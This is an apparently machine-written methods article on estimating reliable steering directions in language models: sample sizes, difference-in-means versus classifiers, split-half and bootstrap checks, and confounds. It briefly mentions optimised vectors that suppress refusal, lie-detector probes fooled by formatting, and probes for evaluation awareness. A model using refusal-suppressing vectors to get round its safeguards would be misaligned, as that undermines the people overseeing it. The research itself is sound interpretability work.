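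Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, measured how dataset size affected the model's answers rather than the direction itself. They steered Llama 3 Instruct models with 8 and 70 billion parameters towards personality traits, political bias and several safety-related behaviours, then counted how often the models chose the answer that matched the behaviour. Using 160 examples, a fifth of the training data, worked about as well as using all of it. They then tried sizes from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), and the results began to converge at around 100 examples. Their summary puts the point of diminishing returns at about 80.

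They also measured how much steering damaged the models' performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. These are the changes relative to the unsteered model at a steering strength of 2:

| Examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7% | −8.9% | −4.8% | +3.2% | +2.1% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0% | −31.6% | −17.3% | −9.0% | −13.8% | −8.4% |

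On this measure, nearly all the benefit comes from the first five examples. A likely reason is that an average of a few difference vectors contains about as much of g as an average of many, but much more noise. At ρ = 0.1, the noise in a single difference vector is three times as long as g. In an average of five it is 1.3 times as long, and in an average of 89 it is a third as long. At the same steering strength, the single vector therefore pushes the activations much further in directions unrelated to the behaviour. The larger model still loses about 8 per cent with 89 examples, which suggests that something other than sampling noise causes the remaining loss.

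Bas and Novak found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of data and the steering coefficient, the number that multiplies the vector. With small datasets, the behaviour peaked at low coefficients. With larger ones, it kept getting stronger as the coefficient rose, and text quality collapsed only at higher coefficients. They plot this result for a single persona, a vegan, so it is weak evidence about how much data other behaviours need.

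They also observed that the raw difference between the two sides shrank as they added examples, as the calculation predicts, because averaging removes noise and so shortens the vector. At ρ = 0.1, an average of five difference vectors is 1.6 times as long as an average of 100. Unless researchers first scale the vectors to the same length, a coefficient of 5 on the smaller dataset changes the activations by as much as a coefficient of 8 on the larger one. Part of the larger dataset's apparent tolerance for stronger steering could therefore come from its shorter vector. But the smaller dataset's extra length is noise, so the larger dataset also has a real advantage.

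### Why 80 or 150 is not a rule

A cosine of 0.95 with the limit requires a ρ of about 0.10 at 80 pairs and about 0.06 at 150. At 80 pairs, the cosine would be 0.99 if ρ were 0.3 and 0.79 if ρ were 0.02. Braun's experiment kept the model, layer and prompt format fixed, yet some datasets settled much faster than others, and those that steered well tended to settle faster. Hao and colleagues averaged over behaviours, so their figure of 80 pairs may not hold for any particular behaviour.

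The studies also measured different things. Braun's figure of 150 pairs is based on the angle between vectors, while Hao and colleagues' 80 is based on changes in multiple-choice answers, which may stop changing before the vector does. Based on their MMLU results, the figure would have been about five. A direction used to identify credible sources in new text might need more pairs than any of these, because leftover noise adds to every score. All three studies used open-weight Llama models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the numbers could differ for a much larger model.

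Improving the pairs can raise the number needed. Suppose a researcher replaces the "unverified rumor" wording with subtler contrasts, which halves the length of g without changing the noise. If ρ was 0.3, it falls to about 0.10, and reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes 87 pairs instead of 22. The subtler pairs can still be better, since a shared confound may explain why the old ones agreed so well.

It therefore makes more sense to estimate the number of pairs needed for each dataset than to reuse a number from another. A researcher could write about 30 pairs, each on its own topic, and estimate ρ from them. If the estimate is 0.1, another 54 pairs should bring the cosine with the limit to about 0.95. She can then estimate ρ again from all 84 pairs and check the prediction by comparing directions from separate halves of the data. If the first estimate is 0.01, checking whether the pairs mix several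 properties that the model represents separately, such as expertise and first-hand knowledge, would be more useful than adding pairs.

### Which estimator to use with few pairs

Besides its advantage in the steering results that Im and Li reported, the difference in means requires very little fitting. The alternatives can pick up features of the data unrelated to the average difference, and some of these problems get worse with few pairs.

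Im and Li point out that if every pair had the same difference vector, the difference in means would recover it perfectly, but there would be no first principal component, because nothing would vary. Some researchers avoid this by adding the negative of each difference vector to the data, which makes the average zero and keeps g in the calculation. The first component is then the unit vector v that maximises the average of (dᵢ·v)².

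This works well if the noise spreads evenly over many dimensions. But if the noise along one axis has a variance larger than ρ, and little of that noise lies along g, the component will follow that axis even with unlimited pairs. Randomised answer letters can produce such an axis. The difference between "A" and "B" changes sign from pair to pair, so it averages out of the difference in means, but its square is always positive. This may partly explain why principal components did badly in Im and Li's comparison, which used multiple-choice questions. In their plot of the activations for corrigibility, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the component.

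Some evidence, however, favours the principal component. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) prefers it because it best separated an empathetic style from a formal one. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the mean cosine between the two styles' directions across layers was lowest with the principal component, at 0.41, compared with 0.49 with a classifier and 0.53 with the difference in means.

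However, noise can also lower the cosine between two estimates. If the two limit directions have a cosine of 0.6, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with its own limit, the estimates will have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49. An estimator that added more noise would lower the cosine further, and so would seem to separate the styles better. The comparison therefore can't show which estimator comes closest to either style.

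Classifiers have a different weakness, which is that they can succeed by fitting noise. Thirty pairs give 60 activations, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 60 points perfectly in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, even if the labels are random. Im and Li show that when training starts from zero, the first step points approximately along the difference in means, but they warn that later steps can move far from it, especially when there are few samples. Stopping early or penalising large weights should limit this. In a small model of tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that a stronger penalty made classifier-based vectors more stable.

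Their experiments also allow a rough comparison of how stable three extraction methods are. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where N is the number of random examples, to the variance of vectors from BERT, an older language model that they used as a sentiment classifier. If the variance fell purely as 1/N, going from 10 to 300 random examples would divide it by 30. In the fitted curves for one layer, the variance fell by almost exactly that factor for the difference in means, by a factor of about 4 for logistic regression, and by about 2 for a support vector machine, another standard classifier. These experiments added random examples to a fixed set of concept examples, so the ratios may differ for contrast pairs, but the ranking is probably relevant.

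A classifier can be the better choice for reading when data are plentiful. Activations in both groups may vary widely along an irrelevant axis that isn't at right angles to the difference in means, so the groups overlap along that difference. A classifier can find a direction that avoids this variation and separates the groups. But it has to learn their shape as well as their centres, and a few dozen pairs are usually too few for that, so the difference in means is the sensible default for small datasets.

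### Directions from a single example

With one pair, the formula gives a cosine of √ρ with the limit direction, which is 0.55, 0.32 and 0.14 for the three values of ρ in the first table. Steering with a single pair can still work, as it did with "Love" and "Hate", because even a cosine of 0.32 is large in thousands of dimensions. But another pair with the same meaning could give a very different vector.

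Hao and colleagues also tried vectors from one pair of short instructions, such as one to maximise control over decisions and one to defer to humans. These vectors transferred poorly to multiple-choice questions in the 8-billion-parameter model and did somewhat better in the larger one. The instructions were also a different kind of text from the multiple-choice pairs, so the number of pairs is not the only possible explanation for the poor transfer. Published methods can also differ in where they add the vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), activation addition adds its single-pair vector at one token position, while contrastive activation addition adds its averaged vector at every token the model generates.

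The extreme case uses no pairs. A researcher picks one prompt and one target response, then adjusts a vector by gradient descent until adding it makes the model likely to give that response. This can be useful when nobody can write both sides of a pair, for instance because the prompts that trigger a harmful behaviour are unknown. Some vectors made this way, including ones that suppress refusal, also work on many other prompts, but their success varies greatly with the training example.

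The formula for n pairs does not apply to these vectors, because many different vectors could produce the same response to the same prompt and optimisation finds only one of them. To learn how reliable the method is, a researcher has to repeat it with different training examples and report the whole range of results. If she only needs one vector that works, she can reasonably pick the best of 20, provided she then tests it on prompts she didn't use to choose it.

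## Testing whether other pairs give the same direction

The formula for n pairs predicts how close a direction is to its limit, but the prediction depends on assumptions about the noise. A more direct check is to rebuild the direction from other pairs and measure the cosine between the two versions. Writing a second dataset takes a lot of work, so researchers usually split or resample the pairs they already have. The same data can give a discouraging or an excellent result depending on how they do this.

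### What a seed changes

Papers often report that a result holds "across seeds". A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so rerunning a program with a new seed changes its random choices and nothing else. Seed variation can therefore mean several different things:

| Random choice | What agreement between seeds is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Which pairs the program draws from a larger pool | Other pairs from that pool give a similar direction, after a correction for overlap |
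| Which words a language model picks when it writes the pairs | The same writing instructions keep producing pairs that give a similar direction |
| The starting values of a vector found by training | Training ends in about the same place each time |
| Which words the steered model picks during a test | The measured effect doesn't depend on a few lucky outputs |

Once the pairs, layer and token position are fixed, computing the difference in means involves no random choice. The model computes the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the resulting vector is the same. Repeating the extraction with ten different seeds would therefore give vectors with cosines of 1.00 to each other, even if the pairs had nothing in common.

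A trained vector depends on the seed, but comparing seeds shows little about how much the vector depends on the data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a direction for the overall preferences of 941 users, trained on their choices between answers. After 1,500 training steps, directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.82 because training had not yet settled. After 10,000 steps, the average was 0.9999. But directions trained on separate halves of the users had a cosine of only 0.37.

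The directions from the two halves were almost interchangeable as predictors. On the same new choices, their accuracies were within 0.002 of each other, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen if the vectors differ mainly along axes on which the activations hardly vary, since those axes contribute little to any score. A researcher who only wants to score similar texts could therefore compare scores instead of vectors. The cosine between the vectors matters more for steering, which adds the whole vector, including the parts that had little effect on the scores.

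### Splitting the pairs by topic

Split-half agreement uses two sets of pairs with no members in common. Suppose a researcher has 48 credibility pairs on 24 topics, with two pairs on each. The procedure is:

1. Fix the layer and token position in advance, or choose them using other topics.
2. Shuffle the topics and put 12 in each half, keeping both pairs on a topic together.
3. Average the difference vectors in each half and compute the cosine between the two averages.
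4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times and average the cosines.

Step 1 matters because chance partly determines which layer has the highest agreement on a particular set of pairs. Step 2 matters because pairs on the same topic share noise. Suppose ρ between topics is 0.1 and pairs on the same topic share half their noise variance, as in the earlier example. Splitting by topic then gives an agreement of 0.64. Putting one pair from every topic into each half gives 0.86, because both halves then share the noise specific to topics such as grass and the sky.

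Some datasets are better split by something other than topic. All the examples in Bas and Novak's datasets, for instance, come from five prompts on each side of the contrast, so splitting by prompt would make more sense. If several people wrote the pairs, splitting by writer would test whether the direction depends on one person's habits.

Averaging over 100 splits keeps the result from depending on any one split, but every split reuses the same 48 pairs. Running a thousand splits would therefore add almost no information, and the spread of results across splits is not a confidence interval.

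Agreement between halves also understates the reliability of the full dataset, because each half has only half the pairs. If the cosine between the two halves' directions is r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a cosine of 2r/(1 + r) between directions from two separate datasets of the full size. The square root of that value is again the cosine between the full dataset's direction and the limit direction. If r is 0.64, these two cosines are 0.78 and 0.88.

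### How overlap inflates agreement

A common shortcut is to draw two random samples independently, each containing half of the full set of pairs, and compare their directions. The samples share about half their pairs, which contribute the same noise to both averages. If the data are pure noise, the cosine between the two directions is therefore about 0.5 rather than zero.

More generally, suppose each sample contains a fraction f of the pool, and that two samples of the same size with no shared members would have an agreement of r. The cosine between the overlapping samples is then about

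c = f + (1 − f)r

so r = (c − f)/(1 − f). A measured cosine of 0.90 implies an r of 0.80 if each sample contains half of the pool. It implies only 0.50 if each contains 80 per cent. If each contains 90 per cent, a cosine of 0.90 is what pure noise would give.

The direction for users' preferences may be an example. Versions extracted from different splits of the data had a cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.37 for versions extracted from separate halves of the users, presumably because the different splits shared much of their data. Under the same assumptions, two training sets that each contained a random three quarters of the users would give a cosine of about 0.87.

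In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's comparison with a 500-pair reference needed a similar correction because the reference included the pairs being tested.

### Resampling and leaving out topics

The bootstrap imitates the collection of a new dataset by drawing from the existing one. For the 24 credibility topics:

1. Draw 24 topics at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep both pairs on each topic.
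2. Compute the direction from the drawn topics, counting a topic twice if it appears twice.
3. Record its cosine with the original direction, and any other result of interest.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times.

The bootstrap produces many plausible directions, so it can give a range for anything the researcher computes from the direction, such as an article's credibility score. If the score is positive with half of the directions and negative with the other half, the researcher can't use it to classify the article.

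The cosines should be interpreted carefully because each draw contains only about 15 different topics, all from the original set. Drawing with replacement adds about as much noise as the original average contains. If the squared length of the original noise is s times that of g, the original direction's cosine with the limit is 1/√(1 + s), whereas a resampled direction's cosine with the original is √[(1 + s)/(1 + 2s)].

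| s | Original direction and limit | Resampled direction and original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Pure noise | 0 | 0.71 |

The bootstrap therefore estimates reliability accurately for good directions but greatly overestimates it for bad ones. A bootstrap cosine of 0.77, which may look acceptable, corresponds to a direction that is mostly noise.

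Some papers report bootstrap results on another scale. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on steering a model towards a particular language, defines the stability of a set of directions as one minus the average sine of the angles between the resampled and reference sets. For a single direction, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.69 on this scale, and the cosine of 0.71 that pure noise gives becomes 0.29. The paper's overall score is a weighted average of this number and the stability of the test results, so stable test results could partly hide an unstable direction.

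The third procedure, the jackknife, leaves out one topic at a time. The researcher computes a statistic T, such as the split-half agreement, once without each of the m topics. If T₋ⱼ is the value without topic j and T̄ is the average of these values, the standard error of T is

√[ ((m − 1)/m) Σ (T₋ⱼ − T̄)² ]

For 24 topics, the quantity inside the square root is about 22 times the ordinary variance of the T₋ⱼ. The factor is this large because any two of the reduced datasets share 22 topics, so their results differ much less than results from fresh samples would.

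Leaving out one topic of 24 would give a direction with a cosine of about 0.98 to the full one even if the data were pure noise, so researchers shouldn't report these cosines as evidence of stability. It is more useful to check which topic changes the direction most when left out, since its pairs may contain a mistake.

The jackknife is also better than the bootstrap for putting an interval around split-half agreement. When the bootstrap draws a topic twice, one copy can land in each half, which restores the overlap the split was meant to remove.

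### Sentiment directions in three languages

The most thorough test of this kind comes from Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They studied sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba, using 100 contrast pairs per language, four on each of 25 topics. Each pair has a pleased message and an annoyed message about the same topic. They tested three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and AfroLlama V1, all open-weight.

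They used ten topics to choose the layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. Each of 100 random splits put seven of the fifteen topics (28 pairs) in one half and eight (32 pairs) in the other. They also excluded layers at which the sentiment direction resembled a direction for sentence length, meaning that the absolute cosine between the two was 0.15 or more. To build the length direction, they averaged the two activations in each pair and contrasted pairs that had above-median word counts with the rest.

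To see whether the same layers contained usable information about sentiment, they trained a linear classifier on the 40 pairs used to choose the layer and tested it on the other 60. These are the results for natively written text, using final-token activations. Each cell gives the split-half agreement, then the classifier's accuracy (chance is 50 per cent).

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
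| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85, 98% | 0.70, 77% | 0.10, 63% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.87, 100% | 0.76, 81% | 0.40, 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.80, 99% | 0.60, 81% | 0.19, 63% |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.74, 97% | 0.59, 87% | 0.33, 74% |

All twelve classifiers beat chance, with 95 per cent intervals entirely above 50 per cent. But for Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, the agreement is 0.10, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.30, so there is no clear evidence that two samples of about 30 pairs would give related directions.

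These results are compatible because a classifier can beat chance using just a little information about sentiment, whereas two vectors agree closely only if noise makes up a small part of each. Said and colleagues also suggest that different topics may contain different predictive features, which would let classifiers succeed with different weights. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

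Accuracy is a poor substitute for agreement, although the two are related. Both fall from English to Hausa to Yoruba in every model, but among the Hausa results, AfroLlama has the highest accuracy and the lowest agreement.

The differences between languages also follow the average number of tokens per word, which is about 1.1 for English, 1.8 to 2.0 for Hausa and 2.6 to 2.9 for Yoruba. But three languages are too few to establish a cause, and the languages probably also differ in their share of each model's training text. A model trained on little Yoruba may represent sentiment in it more weakly, which would make g short relative to the noise and would also explain the lower accuracy. Some of the disagreement between topics may come from differences between writers, because each language's three authors wrote separate blocks of topics.

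The experiment also compared the difference in means with the weights of classifiers trained on each half. The difference in means had higher agreement between the halves in all 23 comparisons, for example 0.71 against 0.30 for Hausa in the smallest Gemma model. This is expected with about 30 pairs per half, but the comparison somewhat favours the difference in means because it used the layers where that method's agreement was highest.

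### How much the choice of topics matters

Said and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with twenty different splits of the 25 topics, each using ten topics to choose the layer and fifteen for evaluation. English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in all 77 comparisons where every language had an eligible layer. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular split, but the splits don't count as replications because they all reuse the same 25 topics.

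The individual values are much less stable. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.28, and the procedure chose 12 different layers in 18 eligible divisions. For English in the same model, agreement ranged only from 0.83 to 0.89.

The Hausa figures in the table above are somewhat high by luck. Of the twenty divisions, the main one gave the highest agreement in three of the four models. The median agreement over the twenty divisions ranges from 0.48 to 0.66 across the four models, compared with 0.59 to 0.76 in the table. In the smallest Gemma model, the main result is 0.70, and its interval of 0.61 to 0.80 excludes the median of 0.56.

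The interval misses it because, as Said and colleagues point out, the jackknife keeps the chosen layer and the division of topics fixed, and so covers only part of the uncertainty. Chance can also make the agreement unusually low. When they averaged activations over all the tokens instead of using the last one, the 12-billion-parameter model's agreement for English was 0.47 in the main division, the lowest of twenty results with a median of 0.72.

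A researcher with a few dozen pairs should choose the layer again for each new split of the pairs and report the range. If the chosen layer changes nearly every time, the choice is mostly noise.

### From the halves to the limit

The Spearman–Brown correction shows what these agreements imply for a direction built from all 60 evaluation pairs:

| Example | Agreement between halves | Expected agreement between sets of 60 pairs | Cosine with the limit |
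|---|---|---|---|
| English, AfroLlama | 0.737 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Hausa, Gemma 4 E2B (median division) | 0.563 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Yoruba, Gemma 4 E2B | 0.101 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

The least reliable English direction is already fairly close to its limit, but in the Yoruba example only about 18 per cent of the vector's squared length is signal and the rest is noise.

By the same arithmetic, with four pairs per topic, the English direction would need roughly 25 topics to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the limit, and the Yoruba direction would need roughly 620. The Yoruba estimate is very uncertain. It would fall to about 160 topics if the true agreement were 0.30, the top of the interval, and no number of topics would be enough if the true agreement were zero.

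Said and colleagues caution that the correction's assumptions may not hold for these activations. The correction treats the two halves as equally reliable samples from the same population of topics. If a few unusual topics produce most of the disagreement, a single number for the whole dataset can mislead. Leaving out topics one at a time would help to show whether this is happening.

### Agreement between text sources

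Said and colleagues had four versions of the Hausa and Yoruba texts: native writing, human translations from English, machine translations from English, and native writing machine-translated into English and back. Across 15 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations, the direction from native writing had a median cosine of 0.34 with the direction from human translations, 0.40 with the one from machine translations and 0.76 with the one from native writing translated into English and back.

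Noise also lowers the cosine between two estimates, so these figures should be compared with the cosine expected if both sources had the same limit direction. This reference value is √(ab), where a and b are the two sources' split-half agreements, each after the Spearman–Brown correction.

For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the agreement was 0.76 for native writing and 0.63 for machine translation, so the reference value is 0.82. The observed cosine was 0.58, and the interval for the shortfall excluded zero. The interval also excluded zero for Hausa in the other three models at the final token. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and machine-translated pairs seem to have a somewhat different limit direction from natively written ones.

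The results for human translation are less clear. Directions from human translations had the lowest agreement of the four sources in 14 of 15 combinations, so their cosines with directions from native writing have wide intervals, and none of the shortfalls clearly differs from zero. The experiment covers only one dataset, so it doesn't show that human translations are worse in general.

The texts translated into English and back gave cosines above the reference value in all 15 combinations. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the cosine was 0.93 and the reference was 0.86. A cosine above the reference suggests shared noise, which is expected here because every text rewords one in the native set. Using a language model to paraphrase 50 credibility pairs has the same problem. It tests whether the direction depends on the wording, but not whether it depends on the topics or sources, because those stay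 the same.

### High agreement on the wrong property

A direction can also be highly reproducible but capture the wrong property. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, with activations averaged over all tokens, the directions from two independent sets of topics agreed most at the second layer, at 0.943. The direction at that layer was almost identical to the direction for sentence length, with an overlap of 0.997.

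The length-overlap rule excluded this layer and every other layer for that combination. Raising the limit from 0.15 to 0.20 made one layer eligible, with an agreement of 0.39. Without the rule, a researcher choosing layers by agreement would have selected the length direction because it was so stable. This case was easy to catch because length is easy to measure, but a researcher could make the same mistake with a confound that nobody has thought to measure.

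### What two to five runs can establish

Papers that propose new steering methods report a few reruns more often than a split by topic. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler features. The method finds features in neighbouring layers that are active together more often on one side of the dataset, then averages their directions at each layer.

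They redrew the examples for both sides from fixed pools with two seeds, and extracted the vectors from a Gemma model with two billion parameters. The two sets of vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). Changing the seed here changes the data, so this test is more relevant than most seed comparisons. But they don't report how much the two samples overlapped, so 0.90 could be strong or weak evidence that other pairs give the same direction.

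A second experiment in *CircuitSteer* suggests that two samples were too few. For sycophancy, the average cosine between the vectors from two random redraws and those from the original data was only 0.77. The steering results for these redraws match those from the two-seed check to three decimal places, so both experiments apparently used the same runs. If so, the vectors from the two redraws were close to each other, but neither was close to the original.

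When Saadatinia and colleagues redrew only the contrast prompts from the same kind of text, the cosine between the original and new vectors was 0.94 for toxicity but 0.45 for sycophancy, and the reduction in sycophancy from steering fell from 0.070 to 0.014. The sycophancy vector is therefore much less stable than the figure of 0.97 suggests.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses 800 pairs that differ in the words "honest" and "dishonest" to train small changes to the model's weight matrices, rather than averaging difference vectors. Its main score rewards changing answers in the intended direction and penalises wrong or unrelated changes. Clark tested the method on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model with three seeds, each giving training a different starting point. The score was 31.2 for honesty (standard deviation 5.3) and 12.8 for friendliness (standard deviation 15.1).

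If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95 per cent interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side. For honesty, the interval is 18 to 44, which is above the 13.0 that a carefully written prompt achieved. For friendliness, it runs from below zero to about 50, so we can't tell from three runs whether the method beats the prompt's 4.1. We also can't tell, for either trait, what would happen with another set of 800 pairs.

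Clark also tested whether the model was harder to push one way than the other. In 500 runs on several models, only 8 per cent of questions had a consistent answer across seeds. A researcher who did only one run could easily have mistaken an accident of training for a fixed preference of the model.

*Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) finds clusters among a model's activations on harmful prompts and builds a direction from the differences between those clusters and nearby harmless prompts. It repeated the entire process, including the selection of clusters, with five seeds, but used the same examples and data split each time. It measured how much better the direction separated held-out harmful and harmless prompts than the difference in means did.

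The score improved all five times, by between 0.0075 and 0.0127, with a mean of 0.0092 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.0065 to 0.0119. Guérand and Nguyen conclude that random variation between runs does not explain the gain, which seems right. But the difference in means scored about 1.97 in their comparison of models, so the gain is around half a per cent, and a different set of prompts could easily change it by more than that. The test also compares only separation scores, so the five directions themselves might have been rather different.

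A small number of runs can mislead even when they all agree. If an effect is zero and each run is equally likely to come out positive or negative, three runs will all have the same sign a quarter of the time, and five runs will do so one time in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) therefore points out that perfect agreement between five seeds can't reach the usual 5 per cent threshold in a test that uses only their signs. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) reports several effects in random forests that had the same sign across three seeds but were centred very close to zero over 100 seeds.

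That study, which trains models on long-term records of individuals and households, also shows how to combine the two kinds of variation. For one comparison, averaging over the seeds and then resampling households gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which just excludes zero. Resampling both households and seeds gave a wider interval, from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the study reports no effect. For a trained direction, the researcher would similarly draw a new set of topics and a new starting point each time. The difference in means has no starting point, so the researcher only needs to resample the topics.

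## Finding out what else the direction has captured

Splitting or resampling the pairs can't reveal a confound that all of them share, because such a confound makes the halves agree more closely.

### Why more pairs don't remove a confound

Suppose the intended property adds a vector of length 1 to every difference vector, and a confound adds a vector of length k at right angles to it. Even with unlimited pairs, the extracted direction would have a cosine of 1/√(1 + k²) with the property. That is 0.89 if the confound is half as strong as the property, 0.71 if it is equally strong and 0.45 if it is twice as strong.

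Meanwhile, split-half agreement rises towards 1. The table assumes that the noise in each pair has a squared length of 9, which gives ρ = 0.1 when there is no confound.

| Confound | Agreement between two sets of 30 pairs | Cosine with the property, 30 pairs | Agreement between two sets of 300 pairs | Cosine with the property, 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
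| As strong as the property | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Twice as strong | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The direction with the strongest confound is the most reproducible but also the worst estimate of the property, so a researcher who chose between three such datasets by reproducibility would pick the worst one.

The same thing can happen with very large datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested published linear probes, classifiers that score activations along a single direction, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In one test, the correct answer always broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

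The probe with the most training data, 129,776 responses, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It apparently tracked compliance more than truth. In its training data, truthful responses repeated information from the prompt and dishonest ones contradicted it, so truth and compliance were probably correlated.

### Common confounds

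Each pair below contains a confound that would end up in the direction if the rest of the dataset followed the same pattern.

| Confound | Credible side | Unreliable side |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The harbour master says the ferry leaves at six. | A man who was out on the quay with his dog says the ferry leaves at six. |
| Wording and hedging | The ministry confirmed that the bridge is closed. | A blog claimed that the bridge might be closed. |
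| Sentiment | According to an admired surgeon, the operation works. | According to a disgraced surgeon, the operation works. |
| Format | Source: hydrology journal. Claim: the lake is shrinking. | my cousin reckons the lake is shrinking |
| Answer letter | A question about a source whose "reliable" option is always (A), with the answer "A" | The same question with the answer "B" |
| Output label | A geologist says the cave floods. True or false? (The model is about to answer "true".) | A prankster says the cave floods. True or false? (The model is about to answer "false".) |
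| Topic | A chemistry journal reports that gallium melts at 30 degrees. | A fan magazine reports that the singer is moving to Lisbon. |

Length is the easiest property to check, and the most reproducible "sentiment" direction for Yoruba in the previous section actually represented length. A researcher can test whether word count alone predicts which side of the contrast a text comes from, then repeat the test with a sentiment score or a count of hedging words.

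A baseline built on a surface feature, such as prompt length, can rule out only that feature as an explanation for a probe's performance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a probe that tells test prompts from ordinary use. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, was 0.816. Prompt length scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, and the paper concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations. But neither baseline measures whether a prompt has a multiple-choice layout, which later turned out to be a strong cue for probes of this kind.

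A vector can capture specific wording that goes unnoticed until someone steers strongly with it. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a vector for analogies that, at strengths above 2, often made the model repeat the word "Imagine" endlessly. The vector overlapped with the direction that raises that word's logit. Removing the overlap stopped the repetition and shortened the vector by only 1 to 5 per cent. The paper takes this as confirmation that the vector is mostly semantic.

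A small loss of length can correspond to a much larger cosine with the removed component. Removing a component with cosine x leaves √(1 − x²) of the length, so a 5 per cent loss means the cosine was 0.31, and a 1 per cent loss means it was 0.14. The remaining 95 per cent may not be semantic either, because the procedure removed only the words that had caused trouble.

A vector built from words alone is a useful comparison. Wang and colleagues took the model's input embedding for the target word (the token's vector before any layer has processed it), subtracted the embedding for another word, and scaled the result to the length of their clue-list vector. On sentences that already suggested the target, this vector scored 0.43 and the clue-list vector scored 1.28, so the clue lists contributed more than the identity of the two words. The same comparison would work for "journal" and "rumor".

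Directions capture topic mostly when the data are unpaired, since both texts in a good pair concern the same subject. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this on ten concepts with a method that subtracts an overall average instead of matched texts. When about 90 per cent of the examples came from a single one of five topic groups, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. If the topic and concept directions are at right angles, a vector this close to the topic direction can have a cosine of at most 0.53 with the concept direction.

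Matched pairs can still tie a property to one topic. For example, the questions in the widely used corrigibility pairs from Panickssery and colleagues are all about changes to how a language model behaves. In one, the model is asked whether it consents to becoming less helpful to users without a paid subscription. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) warn in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that the resulting vectors may include features related to computer science and language modelling.

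The study did not test whether the direction also captured the topic of the pairs. Much of the topic should cancel because both sides of a pair share the question, but anything specific to accepting a software change, rather than accepting correction in general, would remain. Pairs about a cook who accepts or rejects a change to a recipe would help to tell these apart.

### Answer options that matter even when balanced

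Besides the letter effect described earlier, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering depended on whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No", although they had balanced those options too. For each test question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer at seven steering strengths, fitted a line, and used its slope as their measure of steerability.

Steering tended to work better towards "Yes" than towards "No", but there was no such trend between "A" and "B". Corrigibility was easier to steer when the target answer was "B", while a dataset about self-awareness was easier to steer when it was "A". The answer options explained a large part of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

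A steering vector that still favours one answer letter could make a large share of questions anti-steerable, meaning that steering moves them the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the target answer by 1 logit relative to the other answer, and also raises "A" by 1.5 logits relative to "B". Questions with "A" as the target gain 2.5 logits and questions with "B" lose 0.5. If the targets are evenly split, half the questions move the wrong way even though the average effect is still 1 logit. Tan and colleagues found datasets with two clusters of responses, one of them negative, which fits this explanation, but the clusters could also arise because later layers respond more strongly to steering for some options. Either way, researchers should report the effect separately for each option.

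### A repair that changed only the label

Researchers can assign answer letters at random, but not labels whose meaning is part of the task. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows how such a label can produce a seemingly perfect result.

When asked whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time. This was right for "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". The main test set had 4,957 contradictions, and the model labelled none of them correctly.

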